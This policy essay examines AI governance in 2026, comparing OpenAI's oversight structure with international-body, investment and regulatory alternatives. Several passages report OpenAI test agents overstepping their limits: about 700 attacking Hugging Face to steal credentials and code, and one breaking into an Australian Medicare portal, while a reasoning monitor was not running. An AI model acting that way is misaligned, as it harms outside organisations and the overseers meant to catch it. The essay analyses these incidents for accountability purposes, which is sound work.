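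About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and gone to the police. The monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had not been running on these evaluations.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Even allowing for hindsight, the decision of 27 June is hard to excuse, since staff had already connected the evaluation with the suspicious activity. It is also unclear whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee has the power to stop a release, but it can only use that power against a danger if someone reports the danger to it.

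### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its old records for similar cases and found one in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password and read files that were not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency's address for tip-offs from the public on 10 September, 83 days after the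 breach and at least 29 days after the security team recorded it.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health website on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach, but nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email was sent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to Altman directly about the delay. KBIA also reports that an Australian inquiry would consider criminal charges and examine why the country's own security agencies had not noticed the breach. The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and Australia's deputy prime minister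 called the information "not particularly sensitive".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later conceded that the company should have been much faster. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he promised to alert affected organisations immediately once OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but he set no deadline. He fairly noted that some governments want a full analysis and others want to know at once. But this promise lets OpenAI decide when it is confident, and in Australia's case it had recorded the incident a month before it sent the email.

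### The September pause and the response of regulators

According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that stopping its most advanced training for safety work in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It had also slowed some training in August, after deciding that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

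OpenAI's losses gave it strong reasons not to stop, so the pause counts in its favour. But outsiders learn little about accountability from its statement. If the SSC ordered the pause, the Foundation's control worked as the attorneys general intended, but if the decision was management's, future managers could decide differently. OpenAI could show who decided by publishing the SSC's decision.

Regulators began to use their own powers that autumn. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control" and of a culture that put growth before safety.

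Fines alone may do little to change OpenAI's behaviour. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. The California law, SB 53, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI spent that much about every six minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A court order delaying a model would hurt the company far more than a fine.

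### Letting outsiders look

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get the kind of access employees have. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin assessments. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

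OpenAI's terms for its outside evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. METR will do a narrower study than the one it proposed in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators and deserves credit for inviting them, but agrees that they aren't getting the access Altman pledged.

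The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from conversations with employees, but it may report a refusal to confirm.

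Time matters as much as access for outside auditors, who may learn less from a week of full access than from a year of partial access. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

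### The promises of 2025, a year later

One of the two dated promises in the California and Delaware agreements required the Foundation to have a second director who did not also sit on the PBC's board by late October 2026. Christiano's appointment on 9 September met that deadline almost seven weeks early. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, as the agreements require. He also works for the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

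The other promise was an annual public report on progress towards the mission, and the first was due at about the same time. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain checked in September. It remains unconfirmed whether OpenAI met the deadline.

The same check covered all 20 commitments, and its results reflect OpenAI's secrecy as much as its compliance. Not For Private Gain could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five of them. It presumed compliance with eight more because nothing suggested otherwise, and it reached no verdict on the two dated promises. It judged that OpenAI might be breaking three: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. On independence, for example, two bank executives who joined both boards in July run companies that are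 significant OpenAI customers. The group also judged that OpenAI had only partly kept its promise to reduce risks to teenagers and had not confirmed that certain board committees exist.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that he also compared the Foundation to a corporate charity that serves its parent company's interests.

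Not For Private Gain also opposed the restructuring, but values what the attorneys general won. Under OpenAI's original plan, the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. Now they can take OpenAI to court if it breaks specific promises. The group suggested that this could lead to more supervision in practice than before, even though the nonprofit has less control.

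Kolter's later testimony about delayed models partly answers Weissman's remark, and California's lawsuit suggests that the state did not treat the agreement as a formality. "Illusory" now looks too strong a word where the release of models is concerned, but Weissman has the stronger argument on everything else because the two boards still overlap so heavily. Not For Private Gain warns that the power to appoint directors would mean little if the people holding it were loyal mainly to the business.

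If OpenAI listed its shares, the securities regulator and investors would also oversee it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, wrote in Fortune (2026) that it had asked the regulator to make OpenAI disclose every risk in its governance. A prospectus has to be accurate, and investors can sue if it is not. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so OpenAI's disclosures would more reliably cover conflicts of interest that threaten the share price than dangers to everyone else.

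### Councils, auditors and parliaments

In a treaty organisation, the four powers mostly belong to the council of member states. CERN's Council appoints the director-general for a fixed term and can dismiss them by a two-thirds majority of all members, which has been 17 of 25 since Slovenia joined in 2025. Employees and suppliers have no vote.

Governments can abuse the power to dismiss an organisation's head. In April 2002 the United States, the largest contributor to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and called for his dismissal. Bustani believed that the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation before the war. The members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A year later the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) ruled the dismissal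 unlawful and awarded him his remaining salary plus €50,000, but he did not return to office. His dismissal stood because the most powerful member wanted it, whereas OpenAI's board acted within its discretion in dismissing its chief executive but was reversed within days. An AI body should require its council to publish its reasons before voting to dismiss its head, which would have helped in both cases.

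Auditors can give the council information that does not come from the director. CERN's Council appoints outside auditors to check the accounts. ITER's treaty goes further and requires an independent assessment of management every two years. The 2013 assessment was so critical that it urged a faster change of director-general, and the council chose a new one in November 2014. But accountants and management experts could not have spotted the agents' message board at OpenAI. An AI body's council would need its own technical inspectors, with permanent access to test records and running models, and the director should have no say over their careers.

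Even then, the council would have to pass on what it learned. If an international body's agent had broken into the Medicare portal and Australia had been a member, Australia's delegate could have demanded an explanation from the director and asked for a vote on suspending the tests. Those powers are an advantage over a phone call to Altman. A country outside the body would have been no better off than Australia was.

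National parliaments are one step further away. A member of parliament can question a minister, who instructs a delegate, who has one vote in the council. Parliaments have the most influence over funding. The US Congress ended American funding for ITER in 1998, after years of doubts about its cost, and the country rejoined only in 2003. A parliament can threaten to withdraw funding, but it cannot easily get a particular safety test changed. Secrecy would weaken parliamentary oversight further, because legislators cannot question a minister about research they are not cleared to know about.

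Any member's last resort is to withdraw. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both to save money, and Spain returned in 1983. Neither departure forced CERN to change its research. A state that left an AI body in protest would lose its vote, the inspectors' reports and perhaps its access to the models, and the work it objected to would continue. A threat to leave is serious only when it comes from a member whose money, chips or data centres the others cannot replace, and such a member usually already has the most votes.

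Staff are often the first to notice problems. International organisations are generally immune from national employment law, so many of them, including CERN, let the ILO's tribunal hear their employees' complaints. The tribunal could award compensation to an engineer dismissed for reporting a dangerous experiment, but it could not stop the experiment. Contractors' employees usually have no right to bring complaints there.

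### Immunity from national courts

States give international organisations immunity so that no single member can control them through its own courts. Without immunity, a host government that disliked a council decision could encourage a friendly court to freeze the organisation's bank accounts or seize its computers. That danger would be greater for a laboratory with valuable model weights than for a physics institute.

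CERN's 2004 protocol on privileges and immunities protects it from lawsuits and from the seizure of its property, with a few exceptions. The Council can waive immunity in a particular case, and people can sue over a road accident involving a CERN vehicle or enforce an arbitration award against CERN. In exchange, CERN must provide other ways to settle private disputes. It must put an arbitration clause in its contracts and make suitable arrangements for people who suffer damage but have no contract with it.

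In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which these alternatives were in doubt. Two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt while formally employed by outside firms. When their contracts ended, they asked a German labour court to recognise them as the agency's staff. The agency claimed immunity, and the court refused to hear their case. They then argued that Germany had violated their right of access to a court.

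The European judges unanimously rejected the complaint. They held that states could not escape their human rights duties simply by handing tasks to an international organisation, but that immunity was acceptable if it was proportionate. An important factor was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges thought the men did, because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board and might have claimed damages from the firms that had employed them.

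Later cases showed the limits of that protection. In 2013 the same court upheld the United Nations' immunity against claims by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, and held that the lack of an alternative remedy did not by itself make immunity unlawful. UN peacekeepers introduced cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN has a treaty duty, much like CERN's, to provide ways of settling private claims, but it refused to consider those of the victims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. A promise to provide a remedy is therefore weak unless someone outside the organisation can enforce it.

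American law gives international organisations less immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that finances private companies. The IFC had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station that they said polluted their land and water. Its internal audit had criticised its supervision of the project. A 1945 law gives such organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. Congress has since allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over their commercial activities.

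The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that international organisations' immunity had shrunk in the same way. Chief Justice John Roberts added that an organisation's founding treaty could still grant fuller protection, and that a commercial activity must have a sufficient connection with the United States. The villagers lost on the second point because lower courts later ruled that their case was essentially about conduct in India. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

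### A clinic seeks compensation

Imagine that an AI agent under test is looking for data on waiting times. It breaks into the booking system of a private clinic in Utrecht, the Netherlands, and destroys two years of records. Restoring them costs €2 million. The developer works out in August what happened and tells the clinic in September.

If the developer is OpenAI, the clinic can go to court. It was never a customer, so it has not agreed to OpenAI's terms of use. It could sue in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred, or in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It would probably have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. An American court can order a company to hand over internal records before trial, and a note advising colleagues that stopping a suspicious test "was not required" would be strong evidence. Late notice might hurt the clinic's case, since time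 limits apply to these claims as they did to Musk's. However, courts often count the time only from when a victim could have known of the harm.

The clinic might well recover most of its €2 million in a settlement. It would be less likely to get OpenAI to change how it tests models, because courts mainly award money in such cases. The clinic would have to interest an attorney general in California or Delaware to get that change.

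Now suppose the agent belongs to an international AI body with immunity like CERN's. The Netherlands is one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, so a Dutch court would normally dismiss the case unless the council waived immunity. The clinic would have to use whatever claims procedure the body had set up. If there were none, the clinic could cite *Waite and Kennedy* and argue that it had no reasonable alternative, but after the Srebrenica decision it could not count on winning.

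The clinic might sue in an American court if the test had run in an American data centre. Judges there decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Companies routinely test software, so the claim could fit the exception for commercial activity that *Jam* made available. But the founders could prevent such a suit by writing complete immunity into the treaty. The clinic could also sue the contractor that built the agent. The contractor would reply that it had followed the body's instructions, and a company such as OpenAI would probably insist on legal protection before signing the contract.

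The Dutch clinic would have an advantage it lacks against OpenAI, because its government would sit on the council and could demand compensation and safer tests. A clinic in Kenya would not have this advantage, because Kenya would have no delegate. But Dutch ministers might hesitate to make these demands, since the Netherlands would own part of the body, depend on its models and share the cost of any payment.

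Space law offers a better model than CERN's protocol. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. After the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. The convention also covers international organisations that accept its terms. If an organisation does not pay what it owes within six months, the injured country can collect from its member states.

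Only governments can bring claims under the convention, so the clinic would still need its government's help. An AI treaty could remove that obstacle by letting injured people and companies file claims themselves, wherever they are based. The council should not be able to dismiss the arbitrators, and the time limit for claims should start on the day the body tells the victim what its model did. Members would then have a financial reason to insist on careful testing, since each could have to pay for the damage.

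## Rules and ownership changes that leave private labs in place

A government that finds OpenAI's structure inadequate may have no realistic way to build an alternative. Forethought's plan requires the United States to join, MAGIC requires every other developer to stop, and Europe's new laboratory will start far behind the leading companies. The remaining options let companies keep building AI but change who owns them or what rules they must obey. These options differ in which of OpenAI's three gaps they would close. OpenAI largely interprets its own mission (mandate), the people its models affect have no vote (membership), and few outsiders other than two American attorneys general can correct it (accountability).

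### Letting the world buy shares

Open global investment is the option closest to present arrangements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to one or more companies but encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Even rivals of the host country, probably the United States, could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. It would still set safety rules and could block a product or stop development. The company would strengthen its own governance, for example with a board that met more often and had its own resources for oversight.

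Shares can carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or for founders. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but ratios like these could easily prevent that. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

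Foreign investors would worry that the American government might seize the company just as it became valuable. Bostrom therefore suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. A group of countries could also send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have reason to oppose a seizure.

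Bostrom also thinks that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, even from foreigners. Agreements between governments can be weak, as in 1946, when Congress cut Britain off from the atomic technology it had helped to develop, despite a wartime promise of continued cooperation. However, a foreign government whose shares were taken could receive their full market price and still lose all influence over AGI.

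### What it offers when time is short

The main attraction of Bostrom's model is speed. The companies already exist, private investors would pay for most of the work, and the labs' leaders would resist less than if a public project replaced them. Governments could start without a treaty and sign one later. If AI progress became very fast, ordinary regulation would lag behind, so Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company.

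Shared ownership might also ease international rivalry a little, since a country with a stake in the leading company has less to lose if that company wins. Bostrom concedes that this would not currently be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

Bostrom compares the fairness of the model with that of an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the estimate for shares covers ownership but not votes.

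The Class N stock would limit this model at OpenAI, because a stock market listing would give new shareholders no power over the board unless the Foundation gave up its own. They would gain one useful right, though, because $2 million worth of shares in a listed company is enough to sue over neglect of the public benefit. Even a small country could afford that, though winning the case would still be hard. Without a listing, suing would require a 2% stake, which would cost $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December.

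Open global investment would narrow the membership gap for people and governments with money to invest. The company would still interpret its own mandate, and the host government would remain the only outsider able to stop the company.

### Objections to open global investment

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised the model, and Bostrom answered many of them. One reader had refused to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of encouraging a technology that might destroy humanity. This reader objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments should hesitate to confiscate wealth people had earned under the existing rules, but could tax very large gains more heavily.

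Another reader warned that people who invest in a leading lab lose money if they campaign successfully for strict regulation. This conflict of interest is also serious for governments. Bostrom wants influential shareholders to protect the company from seizure, but the same shareholders could lobby against a six-month safety delay. A finance ministry with billions invested in OpenAI might tell its own regulators to be lenient with the company.

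Others pointed out that insiders often benefit most from a company, and that the builders of a superintelligence might train it to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that government officials abuse their positions too. Under open global investment, a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and the host government, whereas a national project would need only the government's. This double veto is an advantage if the company and the government are independent, but both would probably be American.

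The model also depends on reliable courts. When a reader doubted that investors could trust property rights in China, Bostrom replied that this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. But likelihood matters just as much for a government deciding what to do about Chinese labs.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is trying to sell shares to the public without giving buyers control. It filed in October 2026 for a listing at an expected value of $1.5 trillion, and KSL, an American news site, describes the share structure in the filing. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it divides power between a trust and its seven co-founders.

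| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them through Class N stock | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T stock |
| Who chooses the rest | Nobody else | Shareholders, among whom the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| Where the safety committee sits | On the Foundation's board | On the company's own board |

The founders' votes also count on shareholder proposals, so other investors would lose even if they all voted together. Once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. A hostile investor would then need at least two elections to replace a majority of the board. If the trust's shares passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public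 benefit rules.

OpenAI's Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust, because it appoints the company's whole board and its safety committee can halt a release. But the Foundation's own board overlaps heavily with the company board it supervises. Anthropic's trust could be a better check if its trustees keep more distance from the business, though the founders remain powerful either way. Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, because the trust controls the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and sister of its chief executive, will sit on that committee.

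Anthropic's design may improve accountability inside the company, but it does not change membership. Anthropic or OpenAI could go further by giving a group of governments a "golden share", which Bostrom describes as a share with a veto over specified decisions. If the veto covered only the release of the most dangerous models, governments would gain some control without taking over the business.

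### Four institutions, one step at a time

Governments can also regulate labs without owning any part of them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes national rules, an international inspectorate, a treaty on chips and a joint project led by the United States. Each builds on the one before, but governments could stop after any of them.

National rules would apply to training runs above 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier would reach in about 12 days. At first, companies would only have to notify their government. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before training, open their data centres to auditors and perhaps obtain permission to release a model. The American basis for these rules has weakened since Belfield wrote, because Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

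An International AI Agency would then agree common standards, check that companies followed them and help more countries to use AI. Its staff could begin by comparing companies' promises with what independent testers found, then check chips remotely and finally visit data centres. Belfield expects mutual suspicion would probably keep China out, so the agency might be unable to inspect the Western labs' main competitors.

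The treaty, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate by barring those that did not meet the agency's standards from importing large numbers of advanced chips. Only a few governments would have to agree, because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help for long, since new chips soon outclass old ones. To detect smuggling, inspectors could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. If the chip had been moved to a distant country, the reply would arrive too late, because the signal would have further to travel.

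These three measures would do more for accountability than any change of ownership, because they would cover every large lab in the participating countries. They would also set limits that member governments would help write and that a company could not reinterpret. But the scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or methods for training a model across many small sites, would weaken it.

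### An allied partnership under American control

The joint project is the most ambitious part of Belfield's plan. The American government, its allies and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. They would start with a pilot and expand if it worked. The partnership might eventually get priority access to the best chips, and private labs would then have to join it or build smaller models.

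Belfield's model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet. Lockheed Martin led the work, and partner countries joined at three levels, which determined how much technology they received and how soon. The programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

Belfield compares the allied partnership with private and national projects, and ranks it best on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. The one for legitimacy looks generous, because Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, which would give them less power than America's partners had under even Intelsat's first agreement.

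Allies could still object or leave, and Belfield thinks the threat of losing their money and resources would restrain the United States. That is plausible for the Netherlands, because chipmakers depend on ASML. A partner that contributed only money would have less influence, and an ally that has handed over its knowledge can be excluded, as Britain was in 1946. The partnership would move authority from OpenAI's directors to elected American officials, but it would give other countries little more membership than they have now.

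### Inspectors, a laboratory or both

Some AI safety campaigners regard a CERN for AI as a distraction from the inspectorate that Belfield and others propose. They think the main problem is that nobody can force labs to be careful, and more research would not change that. A public lab that governments could afford would be years behind OpenAI and its rivals, so they would have no reason to slow down for it. Merging all the leading labs might make AI safer, but their chief executives would be unlikely to agree. Politicians also find building something together more appealing than banning something, so a laboratory could draw their attention away from a treaty. These campaigners want governments to agree first on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then create inspectors to enforce them.

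The Hugging Face break-in supports the first part of this argument, because an inspector with the power to stop OpenAI's tests would have been more useful than another research paper. An inspectorate would also be fairly cheap. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI spends the British institute's annual budget, around $80 million, in about eight hours.

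But red lines have hardly been easier to achieve than a joint laboratory. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a September 2025 statement in which more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits and have them in operation by the end of 2026. They did not specify the limits, and the American government was hostile to the idea. Less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement is in force.

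Inspectors also need to know what to look for. The AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An inspector can enforce a rule that models must be monitorable only if someone has found a reliable way to monitor them, which is the best reason to have a research laboratory as well as inspectors.

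Both institutions have had supporters since at least October 2023, when AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other experts called for a treaty with limits on computing power, a CERN for AI safety and a commission to check compliance (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). Belfield similarly proposes that the International AI Agency oversee the allied partnership. The two bodies should have separate leaders and budgets, because an organisation that builds frontier models has a reason to be strict with its competitors and lenient with itself.

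### OpenAI and outside authority

OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) that the world would probably need something like the IAEA to oversee efforts to build superintelligence, including their own. Above a certain level of capability or computing power, this international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that major governments might set up a joint project to absorb existing ones, or that developers might agree to limit how fast AI improved each year. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said they did not know how to organise this.

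By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking mainly about common standards. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman asked countries to adopt them. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

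OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words, so lower is better. For example, a model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The score is easy to calculate, but it depends on the test text. A model can also become much better at hacking through later practice on computer tasks without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

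Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They acknowledged that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Unlike in 2023, they did not suggest who could make that judgement.

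OpenAI now gives more detail about what to limit but less about who should enforce the limit. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, so OpenAI may still propose an enforcer. OpenAI has a good argument for common rules, because its pause in September lost it time against competitors who may not have paused. But without an inspector, each lab would have to trust the others to report their scores and safeguards honestly. The proposal would tighten every lab's mandate without changing membership or accountability.

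Altman and Brockman want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", which fits badly with an international body that builds AI itself. Their plans no longer include the joint government project they suggested in 2023.

### Law, pledges and a possible compact

Others offered different answers to the question of enforcement that autumn.

| Proposal in 2026 | What developers would do | Who would check | Legal force |
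|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside audit and a board committee | Auditors, though the accord does not settle who chooses them | None |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Keep new frontier models off outside networks at first and report serious incidents | A new international body | For governments to decide |
| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | Show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold | Nobody named | Not specified |
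| Amodei's legislation, 30 November | Assess risks and submit to independent tests | Independent evaluators | National law |
| Burnham's G20 compact, planned for 2027 | Keep people in control and disclose risks and incidents | Independent experts | Undecided |

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with Trump, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and no standards for the auditors. It adds little at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee and has since invited outside assessors. The accord may matter more as a draft for legislation, since its signatories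 accepted that governments might later turn its steps into law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law now. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that he called for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and oversight on the day OpenAI published its proposal. He also supports measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An American law would be the quickest way to close much of the accountability gap, because it would bind both OpenAI and its American rivals and courts could enforce it. Other countries would benefit from safer models but would have no part in writing the rules.

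About 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the October letter, which asked for an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. This is a narrower task than the IAEA's. Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner from such a register, if reporting had been compulsory and had a deadline. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and he attributes the recent incidents mainly to bad engineering. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". That strengthens the case for inspectors, who are better at finding security lapses than at predicting what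 a superintelligence might do.

Britain has confirmed that it wants a wider agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. On 30 November he told MPs he hoped the G20 would sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit in November 2027. Its principles would be human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is expected to publish draft technical standards before the summit.

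The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could reach the countries that matter most for an AI race. It would also give middle-sized countries a say in the rules. But enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact would take. One person familiar with the British discussions expects something like a "coalition of the willing", which could go ahead without every G20 member. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

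A United Nations forum offers wider membership but less power. All 193 member states set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment of AI in July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The panel can give poorer countries evidence they could not afford to gather themselves, but it cannot inspect OpenAI or delay a model's release.

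Britain's institute depends on American permission for some of its most important work. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving it early access to their models for safety tests. A compact guaranteeing this access would be worth more to Britain than another list of principles. The compact should also let the institute share urgent warnings with other governments, because a country without a testing institute would otherwise learn of a dangerous model only when the developer chose to disclose it.
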